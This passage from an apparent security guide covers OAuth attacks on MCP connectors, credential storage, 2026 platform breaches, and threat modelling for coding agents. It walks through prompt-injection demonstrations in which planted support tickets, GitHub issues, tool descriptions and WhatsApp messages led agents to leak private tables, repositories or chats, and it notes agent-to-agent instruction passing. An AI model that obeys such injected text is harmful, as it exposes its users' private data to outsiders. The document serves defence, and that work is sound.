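- **Checking who issued a code.** At the end of a sign-in, the client receives a one-time authorization code, which it exchanges for a token. Sign-in services should now state their identity in that response, and the client must compare it with the service it meant to use.
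- **Keeping client credentials apart.** A client may have its own ID and secret for a sign-in service. It must store them under that service's name, must not use them with another service, and has to register again if a server changes its sign-in service.
- **Replacing automatic registration.** The maintainers have deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, by which any client can register itself with a sign-in service. In its place they prefer Client ID Metadata Documents, where the client's ID is a web address with a description of the client.

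The first change adds a check against the mix-up attack. A coding agent may use many sign-in services, including one that an attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the agent send them a code that an honest service issued, so that they can exchange it for an access token. PKCE, an OAuth protection that ties a code to the client that requested it, doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker the proof along with the code. The new check works only if the honest service identifies itself, which the revision recommends but doesn't require.

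The third change leaves a gap on laptops. A metadata document proves who controls a web domain, but not which local program is waiting for the sign-in result. A hostile local connector could use the coding agent's public ID as its own, open a port on the laptop and ask for access to the chat archive. The consent page would show the agent's familiar name, and if the developer approved, the connector would receive the code. Under the guidance, sign-in services should show an additional warning when the result goes to a local address. A developer who did not just start a sign-in should refuse the request.

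None of this affects the database connector's password, since the connector uses stdio.

### The confused-deputy attack on a proxy

A confused deputy is a program with authority of its own that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. In MCP, it can be a proxy server, which gives agents access to another company's API. Suppose the developer reaches the chat archive through a proxy that a third company runs. The chat company knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, no matter how many agents use it. The attack in the Model Context Protocol guidance would then go like this:

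1. The developer connects the coding agent through the proxy and approves the access on the chat company's consent page. A cookie in the browser now records that the developer has approved the proxy.
2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and gives an address they control as the destination for sign-in results.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a sign-in for this new client.
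4. The developer clicks on it, and the proxy forwards the browser to the chat company under its usual ID.
5. The chat company finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token that the proxy accepts, and can read the archive as the developer.

The chat company and the proxy had different information about who was asking:

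```
chat company sees:   client = the proxy           approved before, no question
proxy sees:          client = a new registration  never approved, should ask
```

Only the proxy could have detected that the request came from a stranger's client, so the boundary failed there. To fix this, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before forwarding the browser. The page must name the client, list the rights it requests and show the address that will receive the result. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved, not just that the user once agreed to something. It must also check that the destination address exactly matches the registered one, since a pattern might match an attacker's address.

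The proxy uses a random value called the state, which it typically keeps in a cookie, to match the end of a sign-in to its beginning. It must not set that cookie until the user has approved. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a request that skips the consent page and still passes the state check at the end.

The attack also requires that the proxy let clients register themselves. The deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration will make this rarer, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable. Nothing leaks from the laptop, so the developer cannot prevent the attack by storing the original token carefully.

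### Why a server may not pass tokens on

A proxy that works correctly handles two tokens. The client sends one that is valid only for the proxy, and the proxy uses a second one, which it obtained itself, to call the chat company's API. Its developers could save some work by accepting a token for the chat API from the client and forwarding it:

```
separate tokens:  agent --[for proxy]--> proxy --[for chat API]--> chat API
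passthrough:      agent --[for chat API]--> proxy --[same token]--> chat API
```

With passthrough, the proxy forwards a client's token to the API without checking whom it was issued for. A thief who has stolen a chat token from an unrelated application can therefore send it to the proxy, and the API will accept it because it is genuine. The API's log may then attribute the request to the wrong program, and the proxy can't tell its clients apart. Any client with such a token can also call the API directly and avoid any rate limits or checks the proxy applies.

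MCP therefore forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them. This rule mostly guards against careless servers, since a hostile one can ignore it. Requesting a separate token for each server gives the client some protection, because a hostile server can't use its token anywhere else. But a hostile proxy still holds the second token and can use it to misuse the chat API.

This rule doesn't cover static keys for local connectors. The code-host connector reads an access token from its environment and sends the same token to the code host, which can't distinguish the connector from someone who stole the token.

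A breach at the hosting platform Railway in October 2026 shows the harm a missing audience check can do, although MCP was not involved. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker partially escaped an isolated build and read a credential from the build server. Railway had meant this credential only for completing builds, such as by uploading finished images. But its internal task system accepted it as a trusted client's credential and let the attacker read the stored histories of other builds, including some of their secrets. The same histories contained GitHub tokens that could only read a single repository, so a thief could do far less with one than with the build credential.

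### Keys in a central store

Central storage keeps keys off individual laptops and lets a company replace them in one place, but it also makes that place a target for attackers.

OpenCode Console, an optional hosted service from the makers of the OpenCode agent, stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It adds the right key to each request, so team members can use the models without seeing the key. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into one of its systems. The company told customers by email that this was "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The stored keys were for models rather than connectors, but a service that held database passwords in the same way would have the same weakness. A researcher at Pillar Security told Poireault that the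 OpenCode sign-in flaw had nothing to do with this breach.

OpenCode says that the incident affected 1.4 percent of Console users and that keys "may have been exposed". The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) points out that the company has not said how many people were affected, how many keys the system held, or when the access began. Several users reported charges they had not caused, including one of $1,700. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) notes that some learned of the problem from their bills before the company wrote to them. These are the users' own accounts, but they make it likely that someone used at least some of the keys.

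Deleting a stolen key from Console didn't protect the customer, because the thief could still use it directly with the provider. A spending limit in Console didn't help either, since Console counts only the requests that pass through it. Customers have to revoke the key and limit spending at the service that issued it. Anthropic revoked keys it considered compromised, OpenAI refunded credits, and Google suspended projects with signs of abuse, which would also have interrupted any legitimate work in them.

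Railway had encrypted its customers' variables, but this didn't protect them from the attacker. After the first intrusion, the attacker used a copy of Railway's source code to find a misconfigured identity in the deployment system. That identity led to a machine with a credential that could decrypt the variables, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or in a stolen database copy, but a service that delivers secrets to running programs needs some machine that can decrypt them.

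Railway's engineers received the first alert about six and a half hours after the attacker's initial exploit and replaced the build credential three and a half hours after that. By then the attacker already had the source code, and revoking the credential could not undo that.

### What the October figures measure

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a post for the security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month. The count later rose to 15. Wiz has not found a common flaw or enough evidence to blame a single group.

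Railway gives the most useful figures. Its own investigation found that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. That figure counts workspaces rather than working keys. The attacker also took tokens for linked accounts, such as GitHub, from 1,852 users. Database logs showed that the attacker searched for variables whose names resembled those of AI providers' keys and favoured customers with many variables. Railway estimates the unauthorized AI use at $740,000. That estimate excludes any harm from stolen database passwords or cloud keys, which is harder to price.

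These figures cover hosting platforms, so they don't show what share of MCP connectors use static keys. Neither do Padilla's scans, which left out stdio servers. A team can at least count the static keys its own connectors use by searching every laptop and repository for launch configurations, then noting what each secret permits, who else uses it and when somebody last changed it. The search should include each repository's history, because a key remains there after a developer deletes it from the current file.

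### How quickly thieves use a key

Wiz also traced keys stolen from two companies through one of the affected platforms. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in both cases the first unauthorized use was a single request to test the key, made 30 minutes after the theft.

The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day. On the fourth day, the thieves or their customers made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours. The second key appeared a week later in what looked like a resale pool, where a single address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded despite this key's restrictions. The two cases together probably cost over $100,000 at list prices.

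A one-hour access token would have worked at the first test but expired before the heavy use, unless the thieves also had a refresh token. Replacing the static keys within three days would also have prevented most of the cost. But two cases are too few to rely on such a delay, which probably reflects the time needed to resell access to a model. Someone with a database password could copy the customer table in the first half hour.

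### Four places to keep the secret

The database connector could get its password from an environment variable set in the launch configuration, from the operating system's keychain, or from a secrets manager, a service that stores secrets centrally, checks who asks for them and records each request. Alternatively, a broker could keep the secret outside the agent's and connector's processes and add it to their requests on the way to the service.

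| Method | What a hostile database connector can do | What another hostile program under the same account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Copy the password and use it elsewhere until someone changes it | Read it from the configuration file |
| System keychain | The same, once it has received the password | Varies by system: it may have to ask the user, or may read the unlocked keychain freely |
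| Secrets manager | Copy the password, but a temporary one soon expires | Request the secret itself if it can use the developer's login |
| Broker | Send any request the broker permits, but not take the password away | Send requests too, unless the broker can tell the two programs apart |

The first three methods all put the password in the connector's memory. A keychain is still clearly better than a text file, because it keeps the password out of backups, repositories and any configuration the agent reads. It gives weaker protection against other programs on systems that identify callers only by user account.

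A secrets manager helps most when it can create a temporary database login for each launch. A copied password then works for perhaps an hour, and the database's log shows which launch it belonged to. If the manager returns the same password every time, a hostile connector that gets it once can keep using it. The laptop also needs a credential to log in to the manager, and if that credential is a file in the home folder, any unconfined connector can use it.

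With a broker, the connector might contact a local database proxy, which logs in with the real password. The proxy has to run under a different account or on another machine, because otherwise the connector could read the password from the proxy's files. This setup protects the password from theft, but a hostile connector can still misuse its access by reading every table the broker allows. A benign connector can do the same damage if injected text misleads the model. The database login should therefore have only the rights the connector needs, however the password is supplied.

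A broker must also tie each secret to one destination. Otherwise a hostile connector can name its own server as the destination and receive the secret in the request. The flaw that let project files redirect Claude Code's requests was similar. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, versions before 2.0.65 could leak the user's API key before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

OpenCode Console was a broker that kept keys hidden from the people who used them, but the breach exposed the broker's own store. A flaw in Bifrost, a gateway that holds keys for many model providers, could also expose all of its keys at once. The Hacker News reports that versions before 2.1.0 let anyone who could reach the management interface register a stdio server without logging in, unless an administrator had switched authentication on. Bifrost immediately ran the given command under the gateway's own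 account, which had access to its keys (CVE-2026-90898). A broker that holds credentials should not launch connectors under its own account, and preferably should not launch them at all.

### Replacing a secret after a leak

The advice for OpenCode's customers differs on the order of the steps. Customers who follow the company's email and the providers' guidance would revoke the old key before creating a new one. The security firm Safeguard recommends creating the new key first to avoid an interruption. That order suits a precautionary change, but if someone is already using the stolen key, it gives them more time to do so, and an outage would probably do less harm.

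For the database connector, the administrator would create a new login, update the launch configuration or secrets manager, restart the connector and disable the old login. Changing a password often leaves open connections running, so the administrator should close those too. With OAuth, revoking a refresh token may leave the current access token valid until it expires, because some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time. The administrator should then try the old credential to confirm that the service rejects it. The administrator should also check the service's access log back to the earliest possible date of the theft, since a thief may have created another login or key.

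## Modelling the threat when the agent can read databases and chat histories

A stranger's bug report can lead the agent to post a customer's record in a public comment, even when the code has been reviewed, the sandboxes are tight and the credentials are safe. Those safeguards don't prevent the leak because the database connector is allowed to run the query and the code-host connector is allowed to post the comment.

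### Three conditions for a leak

This kind of leak needs text from an outsider, access to private data, and a channel through which data can get back to the outsider. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls the combination a "lethal trifecta". If the developer's three connectors can all write as well as read, each of them meets all three conditions:

| Connector | Text from outsiders | Private data | Outward channel |
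|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Public bug reports | Private repositories | Public comments |
| Customer database | Support tickets | Customer records | Ticket replies that the customer can read |
| Chat archive | Messages from guests in shared channels | The team's private channels | Posts in shared channels |

The three parts of a leak can come from different connectors, because the host puts all their results into one conversation.

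The channels through which data can leave are the easiest part of the threat model to overlook. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes one in an old Slack connector from Anthropic. An attacker could have the agent post a link to the attacker's server with data embedded in the link. Slack automatically requested the link to generate a preview, which sent the data to the attacker even if the agent could post only in a private channel.

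Opening a link can leak data too. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to the web addresses it opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher at the security company Radware then supplied a set of fixed addresses, and ChatGPT revealed the data through which ones it opened and in what order. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025. A threat model should treat any action an outsider can observe as a possible leak, even if the agent sends no text.

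### A support ticket that exposed Supabase tables

Supabase provides hosted databases, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. A team at General Analysis built a test system in which customers file support tickets and a developer asks Cursor to list the latest ones. An attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens in the ticket.

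The agent logged in as `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the database rules that set which rows each login can see. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* compares this to root, the Unix account that ordinary file permissions don't restrict. A single connector gave the agent the hostile text, the private table and a way to write the answer back.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says Cursor and most other clients ask the user to approve each tool call. A developer who had asked only for a list of tickets would have had good reason to refuse a query about tokens, but would have had to read the query first.

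Supabase replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The case is therefore a demonstration, although Gaire and colleagues list it among real-world incidents. Supabase also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The row-level security rules still applied to customers' logins, but they did not restrict the agent because its login was exempt.

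Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested this on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data.

Its article restates Willison's three conditions in technical terms: a model that interprets language, tools the model can call on its own, and access to private data. This version omits text from outsiders and a channel for sending data out. Almost any useful agent meets the restated conditions, so they are little help to a reviewer deciding what to remove.

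### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a similar attack through GitHub's official server. The test user had one public repository and several private ones, and had connected Claude Desktop to an account with access to all of them. The researchers filed an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report, in the public repository, asking for information about the author's other projects.

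The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching the calls. It doesn't regard the attack as a bug in GitHub's code, and argues that GitHub cannot fix it by changing the server alone.

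GitHub has nevertheless added controls that address parts of the problem. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote server would scan tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as keys and block a call that contains one, unless the user bypasses the block. In December, GitHub (2025) announced the removal of hidden text from issues and pull requests, along with an optional lockdown mode that withholds content from people who cannot push code to a public repository. The December announcement doesn't mention Invariant's test, but the test is a useful way to judge the controls:

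- The secret scan would probably have missed the leak, because a salary and a relocation plan don't look like keys.
- Removing hidden text doesn't help against an instruction written in plain sight.
- Lockdown mode could have kept the hostile issue away from the model. The announcement names the affected tools for reading single issues and pull requests, but no tool for listing or searching issues. Since Invariant's agent went through a list, a team should check whether its version filters lists too.

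Lockdown mode also makes an agent much less useful to an open project, because the agent can't help sort strangers' bug reports if it can't read them. When somebody proposed such a filter earlier in 2025, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it crude because it would hide many useful contributions.

### A tool description that exposed WhatsApp messages

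Outsider text can also come from a connector's author. The host gives the model every connector's tool descriptions, so one connector's description can change how the model uses another connector.

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user has connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server that can read and send messages, and also to a hostile server. The attack went as follows:

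1. At its first launch, the hostile server offered a harmless tool for interesting facts, which the user approved.
2. At its second launch, it gave the same tool a new description. This told the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to another number and to add the user's recent chats to them. The client didn't report the change.
3. When the user next sent a message, the model followed the description and called the trusted server's tool with the attacker's number and the added text.

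The hostile server only had to supply a tool description. The agent never had to call the tool, and a sandbox around the server would not have helped. Invariant Labs says the attack could leak the user's entire chat history if that history was in context. In the published version, the model copied the result of an earlier chat listing, so the leak was limited to what that listing had returned.

Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number rather than a contact's name. The message looked like a short greeting because the copied chats were out of sight to the right. A user could check everything visible on the screen and still approve it.

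In another experiment, the researchers removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The agent read it while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work because the message had to imitate the format of the tool's result. The researchers suggest that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions.

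Archestra's *WhatsApp MCP server* reproduces the connector's documentation, which warns that the connector is subject to the lethal trifecta and that injected text could expose private data. The warning is accurate, but users must still decide whether letting one agent both read and send messages is worth the risk.

### Checking tool descriptions

A hostile tool description can also target the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model send the attacker everything said so far when an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you", appears. The trigger can also be valuable data, such as a string that looks like an API key. A short trial of the connector would probably not trigger the attack.

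The defence is to apply the hash check proposed for launch configurations to the tool list each time the server sends it, before the model sees it. The hash has to cover the full schema as well as the description, because CoSAI warns that attackers can also hide instructions in parameters and default values.

This would have caught the change at the second launch in the WhatsApp test. It wouldn't catch a description that was hostile from the start, so someone still has to read the original. Someone also has to read the server's code, since a tool can behave differently from its description.

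### Message archives and the agent's own transcripts

"Chat history" can mean the messages people sent one another or the record of an agent's sessions, and the two need separate entries in a threat model.

A chat service controls access to its message archive through its own accounts and permissions, so it can refuse a request for a channel the developer hasn't joined. A local copy may lose that protection. The WhatsApp connector, for example, stores all messages in a database file on the user's machine. It sends them to the model only when the agent calls a tool to retrieve them, but another program running under the same user account could normally open the file directly.

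The agent's transcripts contain whatever passed through its conversations. Schlapbach (2026) writes in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that companies often store conversation threads so that an agent can resume after a restart, and that an agent's saved state includes intermediate tool results. In the running example, one transcript could contain a bug report, a customer's record, a private chat message and a database password from an error message.

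| | Team's chat archive | Agent's saved transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Messages and files that people sent | The developer's requests, model output and tool results |
| Systems the data came from | Mainly the chat service | Every connector used in the session |
| Who controls access | The chat company | The host application, or the laptop's file permissions |
| Effect of removing a user's database access | None | Copied rows remain readable |

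The last row matters when an employee changes teams. The database will reject the employee's next query, but the transcript still contains the rows from last month's session. Deleting a customer's record from the database doesn't delete these copies either.

Transcripts can contain attacks as well as secrets. An agent that reads an old session to recover its plan may also read injected text from a bug report included in that session. Gaire and colleagues describe malicious content that persists across sessions through shared files. The safest default is to keep transcripts where the agent's file tools and connectors can't read them, and to delete them after a fixed period. This makes old work harder to resume. A short summary written by the developer can replace most transcripts, provided it leaves out private data and copied instructions.

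### Counting the routes

A route is one combination of an outsider source, a private store and an outward channel that all meet in the same session. The developer's three connectors provide three of each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes. Changes to the setup reduce the number, with each row below keeping the changes above it:

| Setup | Calculation | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| One session; all connectors can read and write | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
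| The database becomes read-only | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| The chat archive becomes read-only | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 |
| Each connector gets its own session | 1 × 1 × 1 for the code host; 0 for the others | 1 |

The last route, which Invariant used, runs from a public bug report to a private repository and back to a public comment. Separating connectors doesn't close it because all three are on the same code host. The developer can close it by giving the session a token that allows it to read only the public repository.

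Using separate sessions without making anything read-only would leave three routes, one inside each connector. The ticket attack on Supabase would be among them.

Unrestricted network access, such as through a tool that opens any web address, adds a fourth channel. The initial setup then has 36 routes instead of 27, and the final setup has four instead of one because every session can send data out again. Limiting network access for one connector's process removes the channel only if no other tool in the session can reach the internet.

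Adding a connector whose author the developer doesn't trust raises the count from 27 routes to 36, because its tool descriptions are a fourth outsider source. If the code-host session can read old transcripts, they are an additional private store in that session and may bring back database and chat data that separate sessions were supposed to keep out.

These numbers count routes. They don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A route that starts with a public bug report is open to anyone with an account at the code host, while one that starts in a shared chat channel may be open to only three known suppliers. A route to the whole customer table counts the same as a route to one row. The count helps a team see what a change removes, but the team still has to examine the routes that remain.

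### What five controls do to the demonstrations

| Control | Supabase ticket | GitHub issue | WhatsApp | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Stops the reply | Stops the pull request | Stops the message | The agent can't post, answer or correct anything |
| Row-level rules | Hide the tokens, if the agent's login obeys the rules | No direct equivalent; repository limits on the token do similar work | None in the connector | Questions about many customers fail |
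| One session per connector | No effect | No effect | Stops the hostile server, but not the hostile message | The user carries findings between sessions |
| Tracking where data came from | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it, if tool descriptions count as outsider text | Rules for every tool; open-ended tasks become harder |
| Approval of outgoing actions | Stops it if the developer reads the request | The same | The dialog hid the leak | Interruptions |

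A read-only role takes little work to set up and is easy to test. The database login should enforce the limit, rather than a flag in the connector. Some databases also have functions that send web requests, and the role shouldn't be able to call those. Willison agrees that Supabase's read-only mode stops an agent from leaking data through database writes, but he still sees an enormous risk in a read-only connection, partly because a different connector can send the data out. With a read-only role, the agent can't repair a bad record or answer a ticket, but it could draft the change for a person to carry out.

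Row-level rules limit how much data a route can leak, but they don't remove the route. To find out why the export fails for one customer, the agent needs that customer's rows. If its login can see only those rows, an injected query for the full table returns nothing more. But the developer then can't use the agent to find out how many other customers have the problem. The rules also don't distinguish an injected query from a legitimate one for the same data.

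Supabase's recommendation to use development or anonymized data goes further, because it removes the database as a private store. In the original setup, this alone reduces the number of routes from 27 to 18. But the failing export may depend on an odd character in the real customer's name, which an anonymized copy might not contain.

### Separating sessions

Invariant proposed a rule that allows one repository per session. It compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. The hostile issue could still mislead the model, but the attempt to read a private repository would fail. The company says this keeps full functionality within the authorized boundaries, which is true for work on a single repository, but a change that affects both a library and an application in separate repositories needs two sessions.

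The rule in Invariant's example applies only to repository tools. An agent that reads a private repository and then posts its contents through the chat connector would not violate it, so a team with several connectors needs a broader rule.

For the export problem, full separation means the developer reads the bug report in one session, looks up the customer in a second and searches the chat in a third, manually copying the customer number and error message between sessions. This is tolerable for an occasional investigation but tedious for someone who does twenty a day.

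Automating the handover can reconnect the sessions. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes attacks in which one agent receives a malicious instruction and passes it to another as an ordinary task. The second agent treats the first as a trusted source and carries out a command it might otherwise have refused. Mohiuddin, who demonstrated the attacks, calls this "protocol pivoting", while Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards it as a form of prompt injection. Under either name, the defence is to pass only narrow values between sessions, such as a customer number that must be eight digits, rather than free-text summaries, which can contain instructions.

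### Tracking where data came from

A host can let the connectors share a session and watch how data moves through it. The simplest version marks the session whenever a condition is met:

```
read a public bug report     mark: outsider text
read the customer table      mark: private data
post a public comment        both marks present: block or ask
```

This would stop the leak in the opening example without requiring the host to recognize a malicious instruction. It would also stop a harmless comment saying that the export is fixed, because the host can't tell whether the model used private data to write it.

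CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) tracks individual values and so can be more selective. Supabase recommends it to teams that run the whole system themselves, including the model. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task from the developer's request and never sees the retrieved text. The quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. For the export problem, the plan might be:

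```
report    = read the bug report                  source: outsider
customer  = extract the customer number          source: outsider
rows      = look up that customer                source: customer database
show rows to the developer                       permitted
```

Ordinary code carries out the plan, records the source of each value and checks every tool call against a policy. An instruction in the bug report reaches only the quarantined model. It may make that model return the wrong customer number, so the developer may see the wrong record, but it can't add a step that posts the record publicly. If the developer had asked for a public comment containing the rows, the policy could block it because of where the rows came from.

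CaMeL has difficulty with requests that can't be planned until the agent has read something. If a user says "Read the report and do whatever is needed to fix the problem", the next step depends on text written by a stranger, which the design prevents. Someone also has to write the policies and decide, for example, whether a support engineer may send customers their own records. The privileged model needs tool descriptions to make a plan, and a hostile description could influence that plan from the start, so CaMeL still depends on vetted servers.

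### Asking only about what leaves

If users must approve every call, they see many prompts about harmless reads, tire of them, and check the few calls that matter less carefully. A host can let the agent read without asking and prompt only when data is about to leave, ideally only if the agent has also read both outsider text and private data in that session. This approach is unsuitable when outsiders can see the read itself, as when the agent fetches a web address the attacker controls.

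As the WhatsApp dialog shows, such a prompt should give the recipient's name from the user's contacts or clearly mark the number as unknown. It should wrap long lines, show the whole message, and label any passage copied from a private store with the store's name. A developer would then have a fair chance of noticing three lines of customer data in a comment about an export bug.

A team whose agent answers dozens of public reports a day may find even these prompts too frequent. It could let the agent post without asking in sessions that hold no private data, and have a person handle reports that need a customer's record.

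### How often does the injected text work?

Invariant's reports don't give a success rate for either demonstration. The demonstrations prove that the routes existed with the clients and models of spring 2025, but newer models may resist the same text better. Supabase doesn't give figures for its warnings and classifiers either.

Forever Security's planted instruction file worked on Codex in more than 90 percent of attempts. Agents are supposed to obey such files, though, so instructions planted in a bug report or support ticket probably work less often. The difference depends on the model, the client and the wording, and a team can only measure it by testing its own setup.

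The team can test for leaks by putting a marked fake record in each private store and, in each outsider source, a harmless instruction asking the agent to copy the record to one of the outward channels. They then run ordinary tasks and count how often the record arrives. The team should repeat the same tasks with each defence switched on and count how many the agent still completes, because people will soon switch off a defence that blocks every leak by blocking most of the work.

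An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to succeed at least once if the attacker repeats it. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, an attacker who files 100 bug reports that the agent reads has a 63 percent chance of at least one leak. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since the same text may fail every time for the same reason, but an attacker can change the text after each failure.

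A small test can't rule out a rate of that size. If none of 20 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and it takes roughly 300 failed attempts in a row to lower that limit to 1 percent. Even then, the result applies only to the texts the team tried. Using a database login without write access doesn't depend on this kind of testing, because the database rejects writes regardless of what the model has read.
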